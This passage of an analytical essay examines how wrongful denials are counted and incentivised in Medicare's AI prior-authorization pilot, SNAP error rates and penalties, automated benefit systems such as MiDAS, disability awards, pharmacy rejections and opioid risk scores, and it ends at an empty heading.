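The regional companies that process Medicare's ordinary claims have no such incentive. CMS pays them what their reviews cost, but it pays WISeR contractors a share of "averted expenses," according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. However, reviewers with no stake in the savings have little reason to look for waste. GAO found in 2016 that less than 1% of claims got a manual review.

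Under the present rule, a contractor would earn nothing in a state where every request met the criteria. A flat fee per request, with penalties for both wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, would avoid the worst incentives to err in either direction.

From July 2026, a doctor who has submitted at least 10 requests and had at least 90% approved can be exempt from review. The exemption spares careful doctors the paperwork, but it gives contractors another reason to deny requests, since they earn nothing from exempt doctors. If a doctor submits 20 requests that all qualify, three false denials that nobody reverses will keep that doctor under review.

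### The first three months

EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records of the pilot and published about 1,000 pages in September. It added more than 800 in October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). EFF opposes the way the pilot uses AI and chose what to highlight, but the documents come from the government and the contractors.

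*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) summarizes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six WISeR contractors.

| Contractor | CMS's complaint | Reply in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey) | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter on February 6, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter (Arizona) | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients by late February | Blamed a late, compressed start and said the clinical reviews were unaffected |
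| Virtix Health (Washington) | Blank or incomplete letters, and "denial patterns that raise questions" | None |
| Innovaccer (Ohio) | Online portal not working by February 5, the extended deadline | None |

Zyter also said it had been meeting the deadlines since February 28. CMS threatened to withhold Innovaccer's payments and ordered Virtix to file a plan to correct its problems, according to *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026).

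EFF found a status report that mentions a request left unanswered for 83 days, when a decision should have taken three. One doctor's office in Ohio reported waiting more than six weeks for the tracking number it needed for billing. Other offices described patients crying in pain while waiting for a decision. These comments came from a feedback form, which unhappy offices are more likely to fill in, so they can't show how common such waits were.

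An April survey of 16 Washington hospitals is somewhat better evidence. The state hospital association, which has an interest in the result, found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two weeks.

A count of false denials doesn't include long waits. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every three months for a spinal injection. In February the clinic told him that he now needed approval, and he had to come back about a month later. The contractor's data count this as an approval, though Curry spent 10 hours on the road and had another month of back pain.

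### What a 53% denial rate means

Virtix refused 53% of the requests it had reviewed, according to a status report from late March. Medicare Advantage insurers refused 7.7% in 2024, though across a much wider range of services. Virtix and one other contractor together issued more than 20,000 denials in the pilot's first three months.

We can calculate a minimum number of false denials from a denial rate only if we know how many requests failed Medicare's rules. Virtix refused 530 of every 1,000 requests. CMS has cited an estimate that about 25% of US health spending is waste. If 25% of the requests to Virtix failed the rules, at least 280 of those 530 refusals were false. If 53% or more failed, every refusal could have been correct. CMS chose these services because it expected a lot of waste, so the share that failed is probably above 25%, but nobody has published it.

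The report may also have counted each resubmission separately, so that a patient refused twice over missing notes and then approved added two denials and one approval to the totals. If so, fewer than 53% of patients ended up without approval.

The exemptions will make denial rates from later in the year hard to compare with this one. Suppose a contractor refuses 300 of 1,000 requests, and 400 of those requests come from careful doctors whose refusal rate is 5%. Once those doctors are exempt, the contractor refuses 280 of the remaining 600. Its denial rate rises from 30% to 47%, even though it decides those 600 requests as it did before.

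### The fall in use

The best evidence on the pilot's overall effect is a study by Neprash and Barnett, published in JAMA on October 26, 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz 2026) summarizes its results. Neprash and Barnett used Epic Cosmos, a database of pooled electronic health records, to compare the six pilot states with other states during the pilot's first six months.

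| Services | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
|---|---|---|
| Epidural steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other targeted services | −22% | −4% |
| Services CMS planned to include but dropped | −2% | +5% |

These are raw changes. Neprash and Barnett estimated that use fell relative to other states by about 15% for the injections and about 20% for the other targeted services. They found no significant change in services the pilot did not target.

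The dropped services are a useful check because CMS had considered them for the same reasons as the others. If doctors in the pilot states had been cutting back on questionable care anyway, use of the dropped services should have fallen too. It fell about 7% relative to other states, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. If that difference reflected a real trend that also affected the targeted services, the pilot's own effect would be closer to 8% for the injections and 13% for the rest.

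The records also include patients who aren't on Medicare, which dilutes the measured effect. If half of the injections went to people in traditional Medicare and nobody else's care changed, a 15% fall overall would mean a 30% fall among the patients the pilot covers.

The effect was weaker in the second quarter than in the first. Doctors may have learned which documents to send, or the contractors may have cleared their backlogs. Some patients who were due for an injection in February may also have received it in May. Any savings or harm would last only for patients who never got the service.

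### Waste avoided or care lost

Suppose doctors in a pilot state used to give 1,000 injections a quarter and now give 850. The missing 150 could include correct denials, false denials, patients still waiting, and patients whose doctors decided not to request approval. The drop alone doesn't show how many fall into each group, and Neprash and Barnett say they can't tell whether the care that didn't happen would have been wasteful.

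Whether the pilot does good depends on how many of the 150 missing injections were needed. If losing a needed injection is five times as bad as paying for an unneeded one, the benefit outweighs the harm only if fewer than 25 were needed. Counting the paperwork and the contractors' fees would lower that number.

CMS could learn most of what is missing from data it already collects or could easily request.

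- **Random re-review.** Independent clinicians could judge 400 refusals from each contractor against Medicare's criteria, which would give the false share of denials within about five percentage points. A similar sample of approvals would show how much waste gets through.
- **The history of each request.** CMS could publish the first decision, the reason, the final decision and the number of days between them. This would separate lasting refusals from missing notes and delays.
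- **Later care.** Medicare's claims show whether patients who were refused an injection went on to have surgery, emergency visits or opioid prescriptions.

CMS already audits whether contractors decide correctly, and it could publish the false denials and false approvals it finds as separate figures. In June, Democratic lawmakers asked the agency for audit results, the reasons for dismissing requests, and the number of refusals that contractors reversed after talking to the doctor.

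A re-review can't include patients whose doctors never submitted a request, and their outcomes are hard to study. If 15% of patients with a diagnosis stopped getting injections and a quarter of those needed them, fewer than 4% of the whole group would be worse off, and the group's average pain score might barely change.

Data from Ohio might help researchers separate the effect of refusals from the effect of paperwork. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until it was, because "auto-affirming is the only path available." If Innovaccer did this, any fall in use in Ohio during that period came from delay, confusion and doctors who stopped submitting requests. Researchers could compare that fall with the one in Washington, where Virtix was refusing about half of its requests, though the comparison would be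 rough because the two states differ in other ways.

False denials could do more harm if CMS extended the pilot. A planning document from June 2025 lists cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances as possible additions. Waiting a month for a back injection is painful, but the same delay in cancer treatment could be fatal.

Congress may end the pilot first. In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have sent Congress the notice launching the pilot before the notice took effect, rejecting the health department's argument that it was only guidance. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal the pilot. A House committee had approved a ban on federal spending on the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary funding law that has kept the pilot running expires on December 11, and Democrats, who have led the opposition to the pilot, take control of both chambers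 on January 3. Even if the pilot ends, clinicians could re-review a random sample of its 2026 decisions, as long as CMS keeps the files.

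## Wrongful denials in public benefits and how official error rates count them

Random re-review is already routine in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once known as food stamps, which helps low-income households in the US buy food. The federal government has historically paid for the benefits, while states decide who qualifies and for how much. Each state must measure its mistakes in paying households and, separately, its mistakes in refusing them, but only the first measurement can cost the state money.

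### Two samples and two error rates

Each state draws one sample from households that receive SNAP and another from households whose benefits it denied, ended or suspended, according to the Department of Agriculture's Food and Nutrition Service, which runs the program. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff re-review about half of those, according to the agency's *SNAP Quality Control*.

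When state auditors review a household that receives SNAP benefits, they check its file, interview the household again and collect new evidence about its circumstances (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). They then calculate the correct benefit and compare it with the actual one, ignoring small differences (up to $56 in fiscal 2024). The payment error rate is the total dollars overpaid and underpaid, divided by all benefits issued.

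USDA (2026) announced in June that that rate was 10.62% in fiscal 2025, or about $10.1 billion. Overpayments accounted for 9.28 points and underpayments for 1.33, according to *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum, 2026). Most overpayments went to households that qualified for SNAP but received too much.

Suppose a household qualifies for $200 a month. If the state pays only $120, the $80 underpayment is included in the payment error rate. If the state wrongly denies the household altogether, the $200 loss is not included, because auditors calculate the rate from a sample of households that receive benefits.

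The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) tracks errors in denials through its case and procedural error rate (CAPER), the share of sampled denials, terminations and suspensions in which the state made at least one mistake, either in the decision or in how it handled the case. The latest national rate, for fiscal 2024, was 43.81% (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). State rates ranged from 7% in South Dakota to 82% in Georgia.

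USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* reports an error rate of 44.5% for fiscal 2023, which includes both wrong decisions and procedural faults. The decision itself was inaccurate in 17% of cases. The notice gave inaccurate information in 18% and was unclear in 15%, and the state acted late in 13%. One case can have several faults. A correct refusal explained in a confusing letter counts as an error, so the rate doesn't mean that 44.5% of refusals were false.

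The 17% is the closest figure SNAP has to the share of denials that are false, and it is similar to the inspector general's estimates for Medicare Advantage. The match is imperfect because a state can deny a household for the wrong reason when another rule would have excluded it anyway, and can correctly apply a deadline to a household that would have qualified. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, calls CAPER roughly a measure of access to SNAP, but that overstates how well it measures access, because many of the errors it counts involve notices and timing.

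The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *FFY 2025 SNAP Performance Report* (2026) gives more detail. In fiscal 2025, reviewers found that 139 of 811 denials and closures, or 17%, were invalid. The report classifies 86 as wrongful closures and 46 as wrongful denials, so most of the errors affected people already receiving SNAP. Thirty-one errors concerned notices, such as letters sent to the wrong address, and 25 concerned the handling of applications, mostly late decisions. The rest, about 10% of all the denials and closures reviewed, involved matters such as miscalculated wages, residency or documents that were already in the file.

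New Mexico's official CAPER a year earlier was 53.56%. A drop of that size in one year suggests that federal and state reviewers count errors differently, though the state may have improved. The state's own payment error rate for 2025, by contrast, was 16.62%, close to the official 16.81%.

Software might help distinguish inadequate explanations from wrong decisions. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) used a language model to translate California's SNAP rules into formal logic. For 50 cases that had gone to appeal, a solver then checked whether the county's stated reason could justify its decision under those rules. A failed check shows that the explanation is legally inadequate, but the household may still have been ineligible. The method would therefore detect one of the faults that CAPER mixes together, and an auditor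 would still have to check the household's circumstances.

### Penalties for only one of the rates

States have long faced penalties for SNAP payment errors. Under the *Food and Nutrition Act of 2008* (2019), a state can owe money if its payment error rate is almost certainly more than 5% above a national benchmark for a second year in a row. Bergh and Rosenbaum of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that opposes the recent cuts to SNAP, point out that wrongful denials carry no comparable penalty.

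Under a 2025 law, H.R. 1, a state's payment error rate will determine what share of SNAP benefits the state itself must pay, starting in October 2027.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to 7.99% | 5% |
| 8% to 9.99% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

States with rates of at least 13.33% get a delay of one or two years, depending on which year's rate qualifies them. Based on the 2025 rates, 35 states would start paying in October 2027, and Bergh and Rosenbaum estimate a total of roughly $9 billion in the first year.

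Congress has not enacted a general delay. On December 6, 2026, the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees released a farm bill that would postpone the payments until fiscal 2030 (Higham, 2026, *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal*). Both chambers still have to pass it and the president has to sign it (Henderson, 2026, *Farm Bill Deal Delays SNAP Cost Shift to States by Two Years*).

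The following table compares four states on both measures, using the latest figures for each.

| State | Payment error rate, 2025 | CAPER, 2024 | What the state would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 2.47% | 7% | Nothing |
| Utah | 5.54% | 67% | Nothing |
| Texas | 9.34% | 66% | 10%, about $725 million |
| Massachusetts | 12.49% | 21% | 15%, about $350 million |

The table shows that what a state would owe has little to do with how well it handles refusals. Utah made mistakes in two thirds of its refusals and would owe nothing, while Massachusetts made mistakes in a fifth and would owe hundreds of millions of dollars. CAPER also counts faulty letters, so the table doesn't prove that Utah wrongly refuses more people than Massachusetts.

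### What the formula rewards

Suppose a state issues $1 billion in benefits and makes $82 million in payment errors. Its error rate is 8.2%, so it owes 10% of the benefits, or $100 million. Households whose wages change from week to week receive $100 million of the benefits, and all of these households qualify for some benefits. Overpayments to them account for $30 million of the errors.

If new paperwork drives away half of these households, benefits fall to $950 million, errors fall to $67 million, and the payment error rate falls to 7.1%. The state now owes 5%, or $47.5 million, and saves $52.5 million. The error rate improves even though the departing families lose $35 million a year in food assistance they were entitled to. Like the insurer that saves money on each false denial, the state has a cost ratio far from society's.

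Another rule gives caseworkers more reason to deny benefits when in doubt. Since 2022, certain procedural errors have made a household's whole benefit count as an overpayment, even if the household qualified and received the right amount, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. Approving a family with a flaw in its paperwork may therefore add $300 to the state's errors, while refusing the family adds nothing.

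The penalties are meant to give states a financial reason to prevent false approvals, since they have little when the federal government pays the whole bill. Turman (2026), in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that delaying the penalties would let states with high error rates keep billing federal taxpayers for improper benefits. States can reduce errors without refusing anyone, by training staff or fixing software. New Jersey cut its payment error rate from 14.33% to 6.86% in a year, mostly before the new law took effect. But the rate alone can't show whether a state improved by calculating benefits more accurately or by excluding people with difficult cases.

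A lower error rate may not mean that a state improved. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, found that states' shares of benefit costs will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone. Nebraska's error rate was 5.90%, a tenth of a point below the first cutoff, and sampling error could easily move it by more than that.

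States appear to be making it harder to get SNAP. In 2026, lawmakers in 35 states introduced about 100 bills in response to the 2025 law, and bills in nine states would require US citizens to document their citizenship, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress’ SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). More than 5 million people have left the program since the law passed. The law also cut eligibility directly, so that figure includes both people who no longer qualify and people who still do.

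Adding wrongly refused benefits to the payment error rate would remove most of the imbalance. If a state refused a household that should have received $200 a month, auditors would record a $200 error, as they do for a $200 overpayment. They would have to interview refused households and calculate what each should have received, as they already do for households that get benefits.

### A simulation of AI review

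States want cheap ways to catch payment errors because so much money is at stake. Chohlas-Wood simulated three ways of choosing what a second reviewer should check before the state issues benefits. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their probability of error, and reviewers search the riskiest ones. In AI-based review, a language model reads each file and flags specific problems, such as a recorded wage that doesn't match the pay stub. In the combined approach, reviewers check the flags in order of risk, then search cases that have none.

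The simulation used the errors that auditors had found in 2024 and didn't run a language model on any files. It assumed that AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file, that 80% of its flags would be right, and that reviewers would fix 80% of the real errors it flagged. It also assumed that AI would miss a job the household never reported, since the documents wouldn't show it.

Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% cutoff. Combined review brought 26 of them below it, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both combined and risk-based review got below the cutoff, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much. The result for AI alone ranged from 14 jurisdictions under narrow assumptions about which errors it can detect to 27 under broad ones.

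The simulation doesn't count false denials, and it couldn't have, because the public file it uses contains only households that were receiving SNAP and qualified for it. It does count corrections of underpayments, which would help some households.

AI review could also cause false denials. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 flags are mistaken, and each mistaken flag leads to a letter asking for another document. If 10% of the households that get these letters don't answer in time, 20 households that qualify could lose benefits because of an unnecessary request. Chohlas-Wood recognizes this risk and recommends that real trials also measure delays, paperwork and access to the correct benefit.

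The same kind of software could check refusals. Suppose it checked 1,000 refusals, of which 170 were wrong, and performed as well as the simulation assumes. It would raise about 170 flags, 136 of them correct, and reviewers would reverse about 109 wrong decisions. At the simulation's five minutes per flag and $30 an hour, this would cost the state about $425 in staff time. That estimate excludes the cost of the software and assumes that all of the errors are visible in the files. Still, the main obstacle is that these corrections would not lower the state's bill.

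### Missouri's phone line

Most SNAP applicants must complete an interview. Missouri didn't schedule these interviews but told applicants to phone a call center, and it denied their applications if they hadn't completed the interview within 30 days of applying. In *Holmes v. Knodell*, applicants sued because they couldn't get through. One plaintiff called ten times in three days. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Missouri had violated their right to due process, partly because of its "reliance on an inadequate automated system and understaffed offices."

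*Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) reports that about half of the state's denials were for missed interviews, though one passage gives the figure as half of all applicants, which would be a much larger number. These denials were procedural, so the state never found out how many of the people qualified. Of the calls that reached the interview queue, 32% ended with the caller hanging up.

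CAPER could easily miss such cases. A reviewer might find a letter asking the applicant to call, a notice of the missed interview and a denial issued on the correct date. The file would look in order because the state's case records don't show the applicant's ten unanswered calls.

Researchers can estimate how many of these people qualified by making the interview easier and counting the additional approvals. In a Los Angeles experiment that Daw and colleagues cite, letting applicants phone for an interview when they chose raised approvals by 6%. The additional people approved met the rules and would otherwise have gone without SNAP, at least for a while. Missouri's applicants could also choose when to call, but that option helps only if someone answers.

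Daw and colleagues model the SNAP call center as a queue. In the usual model, called Erlang-A, a caller who hangs up never returns, which reduces the load. SNAP applicants call back because they need the food, so each abandoned call tends to lead to another call. People already enrolled also call when they renew, typically every 6 to 12 months. An agency that relies on Erlang-A will therefore hire too few staff.

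When the center is overloaded, the model's equations lead to a simple result. Let S be the number of successful interviews that staff can complete in a day, and n the average number that each household needs before it leaves SNAP, including renewals. The center can enroll at most S / n new households a day. If A new households apply each day, the number who eventually give up is

A − S / n.

Suppose 100 households apply each day, staff complete 150 successful interviews, and each household needs two. The center can enroll 75 households a day, and the other 25 give up. If callers became more persistent, the line would get longer, but 25 a day would still give up. If the state lengthened the period between renewals so that households needed an average of 1.5 interviews, the center could enroll all 100 without hiring anyone.

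Missouri had 200 to 300 staff for all of its calls and estimated that it needed more than 400 for interviews alone. Daw and colleagues argue that shorter calls and less frequent renewals, combined with some hiring, could achieve the same improvement with fewer new staff. But their model overstates false denials because it assumes that no one is found ineligible at an interview, and so counts everyone who gives up as a household that would have enrolled.

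### Three automated systems, three ways of finding errors

Michigan, Arkansas and Tennessee each used software that wrongly cut off or reduced people's benefits, and each state's errors were discovered in a different way.

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that looked for fraud. If an employer's records conflicted with a claimant's, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire and could treat a failure to respond as evidence of fraud. It sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a calendar quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and was then laid off would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including those spent unemployed. The penalty was four times the money supposedly owed, plus interest.

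The agency later reviewed the fraud findings made up to August 2015. An early review of about 22,000 fully automated findings found that 93% were wrong, which is the figure people usually quote. The complete review found that 85% of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 23,000 findings in which staff had some role. In total, roughly 44,000 of the 63,000 findings, or 70%, were wrong.

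Because the agency reviewed every finding, these figures have no sampling error. They show what share of fraud findings were false, but not what share of honest claimants MiDAS accused or how much fraud it missed. A claimant who didn't commit fraud may still have been overpaid by accident, so a reversed finding doesn't always mean the full benefit was due. The lower rate for cases with staff involvement suggests that staff caught some mistakes, although those cases may have differed from the others from the start.

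Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment to set how many hours of home care people with disabilities received, up to 56 a week for those with the greatest needs. That year the state switched to an algorithm that put each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32.

That cut alone doesn't give an error rate, because the nurse's 56 hours may also have been wrong. The clearest evidence of error came from the lawsuits, in which the state acknowledged that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Those are errors by any standard, since the program didn't follow its own design. A state judge blocked the algorithm in 2018 because the state hadn't given proper public notice of the change, so the ruling didn't settle how many hours anyone needed.

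Tennessee's Medicaid program adopted a new automated eligibility system, called TEDS, in 2019. Families sued after losing coverage, and in August 2024 a federal judge ruled for them. The court found that the system had put people in the wrong households and that the state had ended coverage without considering every category under which a person might qualify. The trial established that these faults were systematic but did not produce an error rate. To estimate one, the state would have to re-review a random sample of terminations against every category of eligibility.

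Lawsuits seldom succeed without evidence of how a system works. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) surveyed 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions, including some about government benefits. Among those that had ended, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, and people who obtained none won 1 of 11. Stewart warns that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and get that far. Evidence may also be easier to get in strong cases.

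### Both errors in disability awards

Researchers have rarely estimated false denials and false awards together, but they have done so for US disability benefits, which the Social Security Administration pays to people whose health prevents substantial work. In a study published in 1969, the sociologist Saad Nagi had teams of doctors, psychologists, social workers and other specialists assess more than 2,000 applicants and compared their conclusions with the agency's. By the teams' judgment, about 48% of the people the agency refused were disabled, and about 19% of those it accepted were not.

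Hugo Benítez-Silva, Moshe Buchinsky and John Rust got similar results with a different method in a 2004 working paper. They used a survey of older Americans to compare the agency's final decisions, after any appeals, with what applicants said about their ability to work. By this measure, 60% of the people refused were disabled and 20% of those accepted were not, which are the rates Kleven and Kopczuk cite.

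The 60% is the share of denials that were wrong, and a disabled applicant's risk of being refused was much lower. If 75 of every 100 applicants were eventually awarded benefits, 15 of those awards and 15 of the 25 refusals were wrong. That means 75 of the 100 applicants were disabled, 60 who were correctly awarded benefits and 15 who were wrongly refused, so the false denial rate was 20%.

Critics object to measuring disability by applicants' own accounts, because people who want benefits or have stopped working have reasons to describe their health as worse than it is. The same numbers would appear if the agency had decided every case correctly but 15 disabled applicants had said they could work and 15 applicants who weren't disabled had said they couldn't.

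Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust deal with this by assuming that both the agency's decisions and the applicants' accounts can be wrong in individual cases but are right on average. In related work, they found that the two agreed on average, which is evidence against widespread exaggeration by applicants. But if the agency's awards are right on average, the number of false awards must equal the number of false denials. Because the method assumes this balance, it can't show whether the agency is too strict or too lenient overall.

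Later employment provides a partial check on whether denials were correct. The economist John Bound found in 1989 that fewer than half of the men whom the agency refused went back to work, which suggests that many were disabled. Donald Parsons replied that some may have stayed out of work to help an appeal or a new application. Nagi's clinical teams examined applicants directly, which avoids both problems, but a team may apply a more generous standard than the law does.

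Benítez-Silva, Buchinsky and Rust also built a statistical rule from health measures that the agency already considers, and it made fewer classification errors than the agency did. But they scored it against the same disputed measure of disability, so part of its advantage may come from predicting how applicants describe themselves.

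## Rejected prescriptions and refills

Missouri's food-assistance files had no record of unanswered calls. Pharmacies keep a much better record of refusals, because every claim they send gets an electronic response with a date and time.

### What happens at the counter

The pharmacist's claim lists the drug, the quantity and the number of days the supply should last. Within seconds, the benefit manager's software returns either a payment amount or a numbered rejection code. Code 75 means the drug needs prior authorization, 79 means it is too early for a refill, and 608 means the patient must try another drug first.

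Each type of rejection can be wrong for a different reason. If a doctor doubles a patient's dose, a 30-day supply lasts 15 days, but software that still uses the old dose will treat the next refill as 15 days early. A patient who tried the cheaper drug under a previous insurer may get a step therapy rejection because the new insurer has no record of it.

The pharmacist can fix some of these problems on the spot by correcting the claim or entering an override. Otherwise the patient can pay the full price, ask the doctor to request authorization or prescribe a different drug, or leave without the medication. Insurers generally take one to five business days to answer an authorization request, according to Brot and colleagues.

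In Medicare drug plans, a rejection at the pharmacy counter doesn't count as a formal denial. The patient or doctor must first ask the plan for a decision and can appeal only if the plan refuses. Appeal statistics therefore leave out everyone who gives up at the counter.

### Counting days without medicine

Suppose a patient picks up a 30-day supply on March 1. The benefit manager rejects a refill on March 28 and pays for it on April 9. The patient may have had no medicine for the nine days from March 31 to April 8. An analyst with the claims data can repeat this calculation for millions of people and count the prescriptions that nobody picked up.

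The result is a maximum, because some patients have leftover pills or pay cash at another pharmacy. A prescription can be rejected several times as the pharmacist resubmits it, so analysts should count prescriptions rather than rejected claims. Many research files, including Medicare's, contain only filled prescriptions, and benefit managers and pharmacies hold most of the rejection records.

In a 2017 study in *JAMA Cardiology*, Ann Marie Navar and colleagues tracked both insurers' decisions and pharmacy pickups for about 45,000 people with new prescriptions for PCSK9 inhibitors, expensive injections that lower cholesterol. Insurers approved 21% on the first day and 47% eventually. About a third of the patients with approval never picked up the drug, so 31% of the original group received it. That share ranged from 7.5% among patients who owed nothing to more than 75% among those who owed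 over $350.

Abandonment is a poor measure of false denials because many people abandon prescriptions over the price. The share who never got approval, 53%, is also a poor measure, because nobody checked how many of them met their insurers' criteria.

### What random assignment to drug plans can show

Navar's study also can't show how many patients would have taken the drug if insurers hadn't required authorization. Brot and colleagues could estimate this for Medicare's low-income members because Medicare assigns some of them at random to plans with no premium. It does this when a member's plan closes, or raises its premium above the government subsidy, and the member doesn't choose a replacement.

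The plans differ a lot in which drugs they restrict. In New York in 2009, nine were available to these patients without a premium. Four covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor without restriction, two required authorization, and three didn't cover it. About 91% of members stayed in their assigned plan. Because the others may have switched to get a particular drug, the researchers used the assigned plan to correct for switching.

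The researchers found that the restrictions cut use by 26.9%, about as much as adding $441 to the price of each prescription would have. Some patients took related drugs instead, but these were so much cheaper that they offset only 13.5% of the savings. This helps explain why the restrictions saved far more than they cost in paperwork. The paperwork estimate is less certain than the savings estimate because the researchers took the cost of each request and the share that insurers refuse from earlier studies.

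The effect was somewhat smaller for drugs with a high medical benefit, as we would expect if the restrictions screen out less valuable use. It was somewhat larger for non-white and older patients, which is worrying unless those patients needed the drugs less.

In the study, 269 of every 1,000 people who would have taken a drug without the restriction don't take it. Medicare's data don't include the requests or refusals, so anywhere from none to all of the 269 could be lasting false denials.

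Delays are also hard to see. Days of medicine fell by 33.8%, more than the number of users did, so those who still got the drug seem to have received about 9% fewer days of it. Waiting for approval could be part of the reason, but spending on the drug fell by only 21.9%, which suggests that the remaining users weren't typical.

The same design could measure false denials if reviewers also read patients' medical records. Suppose that in plans without the restriction, 700 of every 1,000 users of a drug meet the criteria that the restrictive plans apply. Random assignment means a comparable group in the restrictive plans should also contain 700 such people. If only 600 of them are taking the drug, the restriction has kept it from 100 of the 700 who qualified, or 14%. That count would include patients whose doctors never requested the drug, whom a re-review of denials misses.

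Age limits also allow such comparisons. Alpert and Sun (2025), in *Managing Drug Use Through Administrative Burden*, study Medicaid rules that require authorization for a drug only for children on one side of an age limit. Children just below and just above the limit are otherwise much alike, so a sudden difference in their use of the drug is probably due to the requirement.

### Risk scores for controlled medicines

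Prescriptions for opioids, sedatives and stimulants go through a second check, separate from insurance approval. States keep databases of the controlled medicines that pharmacies dispense, and doctors and pharmacists consult them before prescribing or filling. In many states they also see scores from NarxCare, a Bamboo Health product. NarxCare gives each patient four scores from 0 to 999, one each for narcotics, sedatives, stimulants and overdose risk. The scores depend on doses, overlapping prescriptions, and the number of doctors and pharmacies a patient has used. The company hasn't published the full formula.

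A high score doesn't block a refill, and Bamboo Health says nobody should base a decision on the score alone. But federal rules make pharmacists share responsibility for checking that a controlled prescription has a legitimate medical purpose. Because a pharmacist may lose a license for filling a bad prescription but only a customer for refusing a good one, a high score is a strong reason to refuse, even when the pharmacist thinks the patient is probably honest.

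These refusals are much harder to count than insurance rejections. State databases record what pharmacies dispensed, so a refusal leaves no entry. If the patient then fills the prescription elsewhere, the additional pharmacy can raise the score, giving the next pharmacist more reason to refuse.

The journalist Maia Szalavitz described a patient with endometriosis in *WIRED* in 2021. A hospital stopped giving her opioids and sent her home, and her gynecologist then stopped treating her because of her NarxCare score. She eventually learned that her record included controlled medicines prescribed for her dogs. A doctor who knew this would presumably have ignored those prescriptions, but could not have learned it from the score.

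There is little independent evidence on how accurate the scores are. The company's own research linked higher scores to overdose deaths. In 2021, Gerald Cochran and colleagues compared the narcotic score with pharmacy patients' answers to a World Health Organization questionnaire on drug use and proposed cutoffs for sorting patients by risk. Neither approach shows how many refusals were wrong, because that would require checking whether each refused prescription was legitimate.

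Even a fairly accurate overdose risk score would mostly flag patients who won't overdose. Suppose 100 of 10,000 opioid patients will overdose within a year, and a score flags 80 of them along with 10% of everyone else. It flags 1,070 people, of whom 990 won't overdose. That may be acceptable if a flag leads to a phone call to the doctor, but refusing to fill prescriptions for all 1,070 would cut off about 12 patients who won't overdose for each one who will.

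### When opioid treatment stops

Refusing a refill doesn't necessarily protect at-risk patients. Researchers have rarely followed patients after a pharmacy refusal, so the closest evidence comes from studies of people whose doctors stopped or reduced their opioids.

In a 2020 paper in *The BMJ*, Elizabeth Oliva and colleagues studied about 1.4 million patients of the US veterans' health system. Patients who stopped opioids were more likely to die of an overdose or suicide than those who continued. The difference grew with the length of treatment, from about 1.7 times the risk for people who stopped after 30 days or less to 6.8 times the risk for those who stopped after more than 400 days.

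In a 2021 *JAMA* study, Alicia Agnoli and colleagues followed about 114,000 people on stable, long-term opioid doses. After a dose reduction, there were 9.3 overdose or withdrawal events per 100 patients per year, compared with 5.5 otherwise. Mental health crises were roughly twice as common after a reduction, at 7.6 compared with 3.3.

These studies can't prove that stopping caused the harm. A doctor may stop prescribing because a patient is misusing the drug or is already in crisis, and such patients would do worse anyway. Marc Larochelle and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in a 2022 *JAMA Network Open* study of patients with no sign of misuse. About 1% had an overdose or suicide event within 11 months whether their dose stayed the same, fell gradually or stopped abruptly, although the rate was slightly higher with gradual reductions. The true effect is probably smaller than the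 veterans' figures suggest. Sudden withdrawal is still painful, and in 2019 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned doctors against stopping opioids abruptly in dependent patients.

Continuing opioid treatment is dangerous too. In a 2010 study of about 10,000 patients with chronic pain, Kate Dunn and colleagues reported that 1.8% of those taking the equivalent of at least 100 milligrams of morphine a day overdosed each year, compared with 0.2% of those taking less than 20. People other than the patient can also get the drugs once a prescription is filled.

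For a person who has taken opioids for years, wrongly refusing a prescription and wrongly filling one can both be fatal, so it is hard to defend weighting either error much more heavily than the other. Refusing a new patient's suspicious prescription is different because it causes no withdrawal. The pharmacist can often avoid choosing between filling and refusing by dispensing a few days' supply, where the law allows it, and calling the prescriber.

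### Utah's renewal pilot

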